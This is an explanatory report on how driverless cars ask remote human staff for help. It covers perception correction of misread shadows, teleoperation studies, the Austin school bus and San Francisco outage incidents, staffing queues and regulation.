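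A Level 3 car has to ask its driver to take over, because the driver may be reading or watching a film. This takeover request typically combines a message on the display with a sound, and sometimes a vibration in the seat. The driver looks up, works out what is happening and takes hold of the wheel or presses a pedal, and the system then hands over control. If the driver doesn't respond, many systems slow the car to a stop.

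A single "takeover time" can mislead, because a driver may grab the wheel soon after an alarm but need much longer to notice the truck behind, the cyclist alongside and the dark patch ahead. Suppose taking the wheel takes 2 seconds and full awareness takes 8. At 50 km/h, the car covers 28 metres in 2 seconds and 111 metres in 8. If the patch was 30 metres away when the alarm sounded, the driver reaches it holding the wheel but without knowing what the alarm was about, and may swerve around a shadow into the next lane.

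"Is the road ahead clear?" is a much smaller request than a takeover request, which gives the driver the whole task, including the parts that the software was handling well. To answer the question, the driver judges one place, which the display can outline. The system keeps steering and watching the traffic, so the driver doesn't have to check the mirrors first. If the driver doesn't answer, the car can brake.

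The weakness of a narrow question is that a driver can answer it without looking. After pressing "clear" for twenty tree shadows, a driver may press it for the next patch out of habit. A driver who was careful at first is then acting like the careless helper in the earlier comparison of careful and careless helpers. A cabin camera could check whether the driver was looking at the road, but not whether the driver's judgement was sound.

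A person can answer the car using driving controls instead of a button. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes a remote operator with a steering wheel and pedals, whose car has classified a shadow or a road marking as an obstacle. If the operator drives straight on, the software can treat this as information that the patch is safe to cross, and still do the driving itself. The same design could work inside the car, where the driver could press the accelerator lightly to dismiss the detection without switching off the automation.

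A display can also show how uncertain the software is before it asks a question, and there is some evidence that this helps. When Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, showed remote operators the probability that a car would need help, the operators made fewer unnecessary interventions. Brandt, Brandenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles*, consider showing remote assistants what the car has detected, which can help them understand the car but can also make them trust it too much. A crisp box around a shadow looks as definite as one around a pothole, so the display should also show the uncertainty.

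It is hard to decide how often the car should warn drivers. Nearly all patches at the earlier 2 percent braking limit are harmless, and a driver who saw a warning for each one would soon ignore the warnings.

### From the request to the road again

When a driverless car asks about a dark patch, the exchange runs roughly like this:

1. The software finds no path that it rates as safe. It slows or stops the car and sends a request with camera images and other sensor data.
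2. A staff member accepts the request and studies the scene.
3. The staff member answers, for example by marking the patch as clear road.
4. The software checks the answer against its own data and either uses or rejects it.
5. The car drives on, and the staff member closes the request, after watching the car past the patch if necessary.

Most of the time goes into the second step. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, nine experts rated 57 pieces of information that a screen could show at each stage of such an exchange. The resulting design changes from green to blue when the car needs a person. In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml asked 18 people who had just answered simulated requests to rate how relevant different information had been. All 18 gave the front camera view the top score of 7. The mirrors averaged 5.0, the car's speed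 2.6 and the map 1.7. Schrank found in *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance* that the camera's perspective affected how long remote assistants took to decide, and that the best view depended on the scene. Added graphics made up for poor visibility in bad weather. For a dark patch on the road, a close view of the surface would probably help more than a wide view of the street.

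Waymo's fleet is the largest for which staffing figures are available here. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), its staff respond to specific requests from the cars rather than monitoring them continuously, and the automated system can use or reject their advice. The company objects to comparisons with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish.

The newsletter Changing Lanes describes how such a check might work. Knocked-over cones leave a car with low confidence about which lane is open, and a person replies that the left one is. The software then compares that answer with what the car's sensors detect in the left lane. The check is harder to design for a shadow, because the car's detection is itself in doubt. The software has to accept some answers that contradict its detections, or a person could never clear a false positive, but accepting all of them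 would provide no protection. A sensible rule would let the person overrule the camera's label for the shadowed patch, but not a lidar reading of something standing on it or the detection of a pedestrian walking into it.

All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, said their software would ignore dangerous advice, but at least one company's software has accepted a wrong answer.

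As of February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. They work from four centres, two in the Philippines and the others in Arizona and Michigan, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*. Half of the staff are overseas and need a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo also checks applicants' driving and criminal records and tests their colour vision and spatial recognition. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and talks to emergency services.

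Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 42 million seconds a week, and Waymo's cars provide over 400,000 rides in that time, so there are at most 106 seconds of staff time per ride. If each answer took 28 seconds, staff who were never idle could answer fewer than four questions per ride. The real number must be lower, but no operator discloses it. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (Le Large, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) cites figures for Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since shut down. Cruise needed about 1.5 workers per vehicle, including remote staff, and they intervened every 2.5 miles. Waymo's ratio counts only remote assistance staff on duty at one moment, so the two ratios can't be compared directly.

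Network delay varies more between companies than you would expect from Waymo's figures alone. The table shows the one-way delays in the Markey report. Waymo's typical delays are medians.

| Operator | Typical delay (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 to the staff, 80 back | – |
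| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not provided | not provided |

If the delay is the same in both directions, the network adds half a second in total when a car sends a question to Waymo's overseas staff and gets an answer. That is less than 2 percent of a 28-second exchange, so it hardly matters while the car is standing still, but it matters much more when the car is moving and a staff member needs to stop it.

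Tesla's remote staff can also take over the driving, at up to 10 mph. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time, compared with 4.2 metres at 50 km/h, so the speed limit is a sensible precaution. Remote driving is still a clumsy way to handle a misread shadow, because the person has to steer and brake using delayed video when only one label is wrong. However, it works even if the software has no way for staff to correct the label.

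Remote staff can also have narrower powers. FreightWaves reports that Bot Auto, which runs driverless trucks, lets its staff switch on the hazard lights and help shut a truck down when a police officer asks.

### Marking a shadow as clear road

Perception modification corrects the label directly. *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle* (Feiler and Diermeyer, 2021) describes a design for cars that stop because of a false positive or an unfamiliar object that they could safely ignore. Feiler and Diermeyer reasoned that a path planner normally searches all the free space around the car, so if it finds no path where one exists, the mistake is probably in the perception system's description of the road. They concluded that correcting that description makes more sense than having a person draw a path.

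For a car that has stopped at a tree's shadow, the correction would work as follows:

1. The operator's screen combines the camera video with the detected objects, the occupancy grid and the car's planned path in a single 3D view.
2. The operator clicks points on the road to draw a polygon around the shadow.
3. The software tags the detections inside the polygon as ignored and passes the corrected object list and grid to the planner.
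4. The planner computes a new path, which appears on the screen as a preview while the car stays where it is.
5. The operator confirms, and the car follows the path at a limited speed.
6. The operator watches the marked area and withdraws the mark if the area stops being safe.

The software has to correct both the object list and the grid. If it removed the shadow from the list but left the shadow's grid cells marked as occupied, the car would still not drive over them.

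If the operator draws the polygon too large, it may also cover a real kerb or a parked bicycle. The preview shows which detections the software would ignore and where the car would go, so the operator can redraw the polygon before the car moves.

The car remains responsible for everything outside the marked area. Inside it, the car may no longer avoid collisions reliably, because it has been told to ignore what it detected there. Shi and colleagues therefore consider continuous monitoring mandatory whenever a remote assistant sends a car into an area it would not have entered on its own.

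Limiting the car's speed gives the operator time to withdraw the mark. If a child runs into the marked area, the operator must see the delayed video, react, and send the withdrawal back. If this takes 2 seconds and the car then brakes gently, the car travels 7 metres before stopping from 10 km/h and 28 metres from 30 km/h. A developer could reduce the danger by having the software ignore only the original detection and still brake for anything that enters the area later.

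In the version that Majstorović and colleagues describe, the operator can also classify the marked area as an obstacle instead of free space. This would let a person mark a pothole that the software missed, but only if something else had already made the car ask for help.

Feiler and Diermeyer tested the design only in a simulator, with a simple planner that drove straight ahead. They placed false positives in the object list, in the grid, and in both. Another case had a false positive one metre in front of a real object, and the last had a correct detection. Operators cleared the false positives and recognised when the car had stopped for good reason. This shows that the method can work, but the tests produced no error rates and left out network delay.

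Kerbl and Diermeyer (2026) extend the method in *How to Assist the Perception of Automated Vehicles Remotely* and present a proof of concept. Earlier work from the same Munich institute had listed things that an extended version could let operators correct, including the car's map, other properties of an object, and the predicted movement of traffic. Correcting the map would help when it still shows an obstacle that road crews have removed.

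Researchers also have better tools for trying the method on real vehicles. *TUM Teleoperation* (Kerbl, Brecht and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software for remote operation whose vehicle interface can carry the car's list of perceived objects. Both control methods included at release are forms of remote driving, so a team would have to add perception modification itself. Companies keep their own tools private. The patent application *Perception Assistance* describes a remote adviser who adjusts how a car perceives an object, after which the car navigates by itself, but an application doesn't show that anyone uses the system.

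Perception modification needs an object list or grid that a person can edit before the planner uses it. End-to-end models generally lack this interface, as Feiler and Diermeyer point out. In these models, a misread shadow affects many internal numbers that no operator could edit by hand. Some also produce a map of their surroundings, but erasing the shadow from that map changes the car's path only if the model uses the map to compute it. Developers could instead train these models to accept an extra input that marks an area as safe, or let the operator choose between several proposed paths.

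### Tests with experts and novices

*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of helping a stopped car. At a workshop in Munich, eight experts from research and industry watched simulated recordings of five situations and ranked the methods for each. In the first situation, bad weather caused a false positive that stopped the car in a one-way street. The table gives the ranks for three of the five situations, with 1 as the best.

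| Method | What the person does | False positive | Unmapped construction site | Left turn in busy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception modification | corrects the car's picture of the road | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Collaborative planning | chooses between paths the car suggests | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | sets points for the car to follow | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct control | steers, accelerates and brakes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
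| Trajectory guidance | draws the path and sets the speed | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shared control | drives, while software prevents collisions | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Perception modification ranked first for the false positive because there was one clear mistake to correct. At the construction site, the whole road layout had changed, and one expert thought the method couldn't solve the problem at all. Half of the experts thought the same about the left turn, because the car's perception of the road contained no obvious error to fix.

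Shared control, by contrast, ranked first overall but last for the false positive, probably because software designed to prevent collisions would also stop the remote driver from steering through an object that isn't there. A company that relied on shared control alone would therefore be poorly equipped to handle misread shadows. Perception modification and collaborative planning tied for second overall. Brecht and colleagues recommend that operators have all three methods.

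Across the five situations, the experts on average expected perception modification to be the fastest method, the least mentally demanding and the most robust against network problems. They ranked it last for controllability, partly because a person can't easily change a decision after sending it. Their speed ranking may be too generous because they assumed that the operator could disconnect right after sending the answer, whereas Feiler and Diermeyer's design requires the operator to keep watching. The experts also judged the methods from videos and descriptions, without using them.

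In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, Nick and colleagues showed 18 participants, aged 19 to 35, six driving scenes filmed on a rainy day. Participants solved each scene with each of three methods. For perception modification, they pressed a button to label an object as free space, a static object or a moving one, which was simpler than drawing a polygon as in the 2021 design.

| | Perception modification | Drawing a path | Setting waypoints |
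|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (s) | 28.1 | 33.6 | 36.3 |
| Workload, from 1 (low) to 21 (high) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Usability score | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

The lower workload with perception modification was statistically significant, but the difference in time was not. Participants liked waypoints least and ranked the other two methods about equally. They also got faster during the session, partly because they saw the same six scenes three times, so responding to an unfamiliar street would probably take longer.

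The Karlsruhe times are well above the ten seconds assumed in the earlier table of asking distances. A car at 50 km/h travels 390 metres in 28 seconds. The study didn't measure how often the answers were right, so it helps to estimate the penalty for the delay, *q*, but not the helper's error rates, *a* and *b*.

Le Large and colleagues simulated an entire exchange between a car and a remote operator. The car detected a smoking manhole cover as an obstacle on a one-lane road, and the operator had to get the car moving again.

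| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 s | the car has stopped in front of the supposed obstacle |
| 31 s | the software requests help |
| 57 s | the operator sends an answer |
| 61 s | the operator approves the new path |
| 78 s | the operator hands control back to the car |

The car stood still for 55 seconds and requested help only after the first 25. Its software used a long standstill as the trigger for a request, which avoids false requests at traffic lights but wastes time when the cause is a doubtful detection. If the car had requested help when the simulation began, 6 seconds before it stopped, and the operator had been equally quick, it would have stood still for 24 seconds. Uncertainty estimates could allow such an early request.

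The operator left the smoke marked as an obstacle, rather than using perception modification, and moved the point where the planner had to stop to the far side of it. The planner then proposed a path straight through the smoke, and the operator watched the car follow it. The car's software received the operator's approval as a continuous signal, to avoid problems if the connection failed.

Moving the stopping point gets the car past a shadow just as well, and it also helps when the obstacle is real. In another simulation, a concrete barrier had fallen off a truck and blocked the lane, so relabelling it as clear road would have been wrong. The operator instead widened the area that the planner could use, which let the car drive around the barrier in a way traffic rules would normally forbid. Both simulations were demonstrations, so they don't show how often operators would choose the right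 correction.

### What European rules allow

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets requirements for highly automated vehicles and the people who support them remotely. A remote assistant must always be ready to help when a car approaches the limits of its operational design domain. The assistant may tell the car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, confirm a manoeuvre the automated system suggests, choose or change the route, and help passengers. The automated system remains responsible for the driving, so steering a car at 10 mph, as Tesla's staff can, goes beyond this role. Germany has separate rules for remote driving. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to the Markey report.

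The power to confirm a manoeuvre is the best fit for a misread shadow. The software could propose driving slowly over the patch, and the assistant could approve after looking at the video. Perception modification also ends with a person approving a path, but the person first changes the car's picture of the road, which is not among the tasks above. A developer planning to use this method in Europe would need to establish with the approval authority whether the edit counts as part of confirming the manoeuvre.

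## How asking for help fails

A driverless car that asks a person for help can get a wrong answer, a late answer or no answer at all. Operators argue that none of these should make the car unsafe, because its software can refuse bad advice and stop by itself. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). But a car in Austin acted on a wrong answer, and cars in San Francisco blocked traffic while waiting for late ones.

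### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up students on the far side of the road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo that passed a school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told it the bus's signals were not active. Three cars had passed the bus in the lane beside it when the Waymo sent its remote staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and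 then the car behind it drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

The NTSB hasn't yet said why the assistant answered "No", but the wording may have contributed. It combines two questions: whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. A person who doubts either one would answer "No" to the whole question. The wording also leaves out that a "No" will send the car past the bus. "Is any red light flashing or any stop arm out?" would be easier to answer, and a "can't tell" button could keep the car where it is.

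The view may have been poor even though the day was clear. The Waymo faced the bus from across the road, so cars in the lane beside the bus passed between them and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. A flashing lamp is also dark for part of each cycle, so a still image might not show it lit, though a few seconds of live video would.

Seeing other drivers pass the bus may also have misled the assistant, because most people stop for a bus with its signals on. Suppose the assistant starts out thinking the signals are equally likely to be on or off, and that a driver passes one time in five when they are on and every time when they are off. Seeing one car pass lowers the probability that the signals are on to 17 percent. Seeing four pass would lower it to 0.2 percent if each driver had judged the bus independently. But drivers often copy the car in front, so four passing cars may be little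 more evidence than one. The passing cars may also have prompted the robotaxi to ask its question. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that they did, while the NTSB gives only the order of events.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two other possible explanations, a network delay and an assistant without an American driving licence, but neither fits well. Delays are typically a fraction of a second, which is too short to matter when the bus stood still while several cars went by. The assistant worked in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who hold only local licences work in the Philippines.

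It is also unclear why the car accepted the answer. Waymo's letter to the senator says that its software refuses suggested paths that are unsafe in real-time conditions. But the lane ahead was probably clear, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong. The car's reason for staying was legal, and it depended on the fact the car had asked about. The same could happen if a person calls a pothole a shadow, because a pothole puts nothing solid in the car's way.

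Waymo's cars have also passed school buses without any human error. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier fault in which cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because their driving system classified them as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo links 12 citations to that fault and says it updated all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, 2025.

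In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars after finding that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA withheld the total from its public summary, so it is unclear how many of the later cases involved remote staff (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

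The NTSB's own inquiry was still open that month. It now includes another case of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus in Austin, on March 25, 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry began in January 2026, and notes that the board's recommendations aren't binding.

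Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, answered that none of the incidents involved a collision and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman disputes the comparison, citing a rough estimate that the cars' record of school bus violations is perhaps ten times worse. In November, Waymo said it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a city can only cite violations that cameras or witnesses catch.

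Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school pickup and drop-off, but Waymo refused. Agreeing would have meant a few hours less service a day, but the cars would not have needed to ask a human for help during those hours.

### Too many questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them and the delays added to the congestion.

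*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo told a California regulator that 829 of its cars were in the outage area. SFCTA's figure therefore appears to count stops, including repeat stops by the same car.

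People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. According to SFCTA, at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

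A Waymo representative told regulators in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). The company apologised at a city hearing in March. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

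When many cars ask for help at once, some can wait minutes for an answer. Suppose 70 remote assistants, about as many as Waymo has on duty worldwide, are all free and take 30 seconds per request. They can answer 140 requests a minute. If 600 cars ask at the same moment, the last 40 get their answers after four and a half minutes.

| Cars asking at once | Assistants free | Wait for the last answer |
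|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 0.5 minutes |
| 600 | 70 | 4.5 minutes |
| 600 | 35 | 9 minutes |
| 1,500 | 70 | 11 minutes |

The third row may be the most realistic of the three long waits, because cars in other cities keep sending requests too. According to Waymo's letter, each request goes only to someone certified for that type, which further reduces the number of people available to answer.

The queue also refills if the cause persists. Suppose each of the 600 cars reaches another dark traffic signal two minutes after its last answer and asks again. Seventy assistants need 4.3 minutes to answer all 600 once, so each car drives for 2 minutes and then waits for 2.3. At any moment, more than half of the fleet is stopped, much of it at junctions.

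The order in which staff answer requests also matters. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

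Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask for help less often. It called the confirmation checks a precaution from its early deployment, and began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross more decisively at traffic lights that have lost power. In the calculation above, if only one car in ten asks, all 60 get an answer within 30 seconds. Achieving this by hiring instead would take 600 assistants. But asking less means the cars make more decisions alone, and Waymo's account doesn't include an error rate for crossings made without a check.

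Doubtful detections could cause a similar surge in requests. If 3,000 cars each ask a question every half hour, 70 assistants can handle the resulting 100 requests a minute, but an increase of just over 40 percent would exceed their capacity. Low sun stretches shadows and dazzles cameras across a whole city at about the same time, and a storm fills potholes and hides lane lines. An operator can't predict a substation fire, but it can predict sunset to the minute and most storms some hours ahead, so it can add staff or withdraw cars beforehand.

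Asking for help less often is riskier with dark patches on the road than with dark traffic lights. Every dark traffic light calls for the same behaviour, so one update can cover the whole fleet, but each dark patch has to be judged separately. Software set to flag fewer dark patches at sunset will also miss more potholes. A narrower remedy would be to share answers between cars. When a person marks a tree's shadow as clear road, the software could apply that answer to other cars at the same spot for the next few minutes, before the shadow moves far, though a wrong answer would also spread to those cars.

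### Lost connections and old images

The San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). LightSource reports that a Waymo spokesperson first said the effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations. The company later blamed the surge in requests. Both explanations could be true. The 7,000 crossings suggest that most cars either had a connection or could decide alone. Smith also raises the possibility that staff did answer but the cars rejected every suggestion.

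Waymo's four staff centres can take over from one another, but that doesn't help if the mobile network around the car has failed. The car then needs another way to connect, such as a different company's network or a satellite link.

Waymo, Motional, Nuro and Zoox all say that a car without a connection can reach a safe stop by itself. This is a good plan for one car, but in an earthquake or a flood, hundreds of cars might stop within the same few minutes on streets that ambulances need.

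A working connection can also show staff an old picture. Zoox says in its letter that even if a staff member's information is stale, the car won't act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This protection depends on the car's sensors detecting what has changed, so it is weaker when the change involves the thing the car couldn't interpret, such as a bus that switches on its signals a second after the camera took the picture.

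When a request waits four minutes in a queue, the picture sent with it is four minutes old by the time somebody opens it. Staff should therefore see live video, and each answer should include the time of the image it was based on, so that the car can discard the answer if the scene has changed. May Mobility's system already blocks expired commands.

### Approving by habit

At Motional and May Mobility, the car can propose a plan that a remote assistant approves. This saves time but makes approval the easiest response. Suppose 98 of every 100 proposals are sound. An assistant who approves all of them without looking is right 98 percent of the time and works faster than careful colleagues. A supervisor who reviews 20 of that person's approvals, chosen at random, has a 67 percent chance of finding no mistake.

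The companies' performance measures may not detect assistants who answer out of habit without looking. Waymo scores its staff on correctness and handling time, and Motional on successful completion and the time taken to connect and resolve requests. Speed is a reasonable goal when a car is blocking a lane, but scoring it favours people who don't look. Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, but this can only deter mistakes that somebody notices. A company could test for habit by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the live queue, including some where the right response is to refuse. Waymo already uses recordings of real events in training.

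Habitual approval can also make the software worse. Motional's letter says plans a person has reviewed can become training data, to reduce the need for help over time. If the reviewer approved a path around a harmless shadow without looking, that path can become a training example of correct driving.

Tiredness probably makes people more likely to approve without looking, and companies manage it differently. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than 8 hours and get a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of the letters gives an error rate, so they don't show whether staff on shorter shifts give better answers.

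There is no evidence that habit played a part in the Austin case. But if most prompts about school buses concern buses with their signals off, the people responding would get into the habit of answering "No."

### When the stopped car is the hazard

A car that waits for an answer needs somewhere to stop without blocking others, and Tandon and colleagues describe several cars that didn't find such a place. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over in places that partly obstructed traffic, including a ramp. In 2026, a car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the car away.

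Smith thinks a car that pauses in a live traffic lane while it waits for help, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably better described as Level 3 automation than Level 4. He has pushed for SAE to include a minimum standard in its definition of the minimal risk condition.

Waymo has built a tool to move cars that stop in an especially dangerous place, the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, they had never used the tool outside training. It comes close to remote driving, which Waymo otherwise rules out, but moving at 2 mph for a few seconds is probably safer than sitting in fast traffic for several minutes.

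When a car comes to a dark patch in such a place, or on a busy ramp, crossing it slowly may be better than stopping to ask a human.

### What the companies keep secret

Senator Markey's inquiry asked seven companies how often their cars ask for help. By the end of March 2026, none had disclosed it. Their letters give different reasons:

| Company | Response |
|---|---|
| Waymo | The figures are trade secrets, and a raw count says little about how well the cars drive |
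| May Mobility | The rate keeps changing, and companies don't measure it in the same way |
| Nuro | Details could create security or privacy risks, or reveal confidential information |
| Tesla | Some answers would reveal trade secrets |
| Aurora | The frequency varies |
| Motional | No frequency, but some figures on the types of request |
| Zoox | A general description without a figure |

Markey's office argues that the public needs the number of help requests to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo replies that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests by themselves before a person answers. If so, a raw count of requests would overstate how much the cars depend on people. But Waymo's statement doesn't include how many requests people answer or how often those answers are wrong.

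Even a small share of requests could be a large number. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars ask once every 10 miles and resolve 90 percent of requests alone. At 4 million miles a week, staff would still answer 40,000 requests, and an error rate of 1 percent would produce 400 wrong answers. Requests that cars later withdraw can also cause delays. Asking early shortens the wait on a normal day, but in a surge these requests may sit in the queue ahead of those from cars that are really stuck.

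May Mobility's concern about comparability is reasonable. Waymo raised a related concern with its California regulator, saying that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed the help it received. A regulator could address this by defining the measures itself and asking for the number of answers per 1,000 miles, the share that changed the car's plan, the longest wait, and the share found to be wrong in a reviewed sample.

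Motional's figures are the most useful for misread road surfaces. The share of its remote interactions that concerned unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent now. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance, but the total number of interactions is unknown, so the drop could partly reflect an increase in other kinds of questions.

At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic during the outage or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster, according to SFCTA. Markey had also asked the companies for their fleet policies, including how many cars each remote assistant supports, and they withheld most of those documents.

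### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, only rules that cover parts of it. Zoox's letter mentions two such rules. California's vehicle regulations require training for remote staff, and a federal exemption lets Zoox use remote guidance if it meets training and reporting conditions. Companies must also report crashes to NHTSA, but a wrong answer from remote staff can go unreported if it causes no crash. The Austin case came to light in a city whose school buses carry cameras.

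The AVSC guide on remote assistance is voluntary. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme, and the auditors confirmed that its practices followed the guide. An audit of training and procedures is useful, but it doesn't measure how often remote staff judge a particular kind of scene correctly.

California has gone furthest in limiting response times, with a law (AB 1777) that requires a 30-second emergency response time from July 2026, according to Machine Herald (2026). The article contrasts this with the 53 minutes a dispatcher spent on hold. The limit helps firefighters who need to move a car, but it doesn't cover how long a car may wait when it asks for help. Answering the cars faster would also leave fewer of them for firefighters to move.

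The state's Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services, has also opened a rulemaking on them. It asked how stopped cars had affected emergency services during the outage. The city's transport agency, SFMTA (2026), reported three events that affected the fire department's response, as well as the dispatchers' long waits.

Several experts want rules that go further. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed a need to regulate how operators use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Koopman suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, which would take cars off the road after repeated violations. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley call for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. A paper Wansley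 co-wrote, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, urges that before an emergency, officials check that companies can meet their obligations. For example, the regulator could run a drill in which several hundred cars request help at once, and measure how long it takes for the last one to get an answer.

The European Union requires that a remote assistant always be ready to help. Taken literally, this would force an operator to have enough assistants on duty for a surge in requests or keep some of its cars parked, because the 600th car in a queue for help has no assistant ready.
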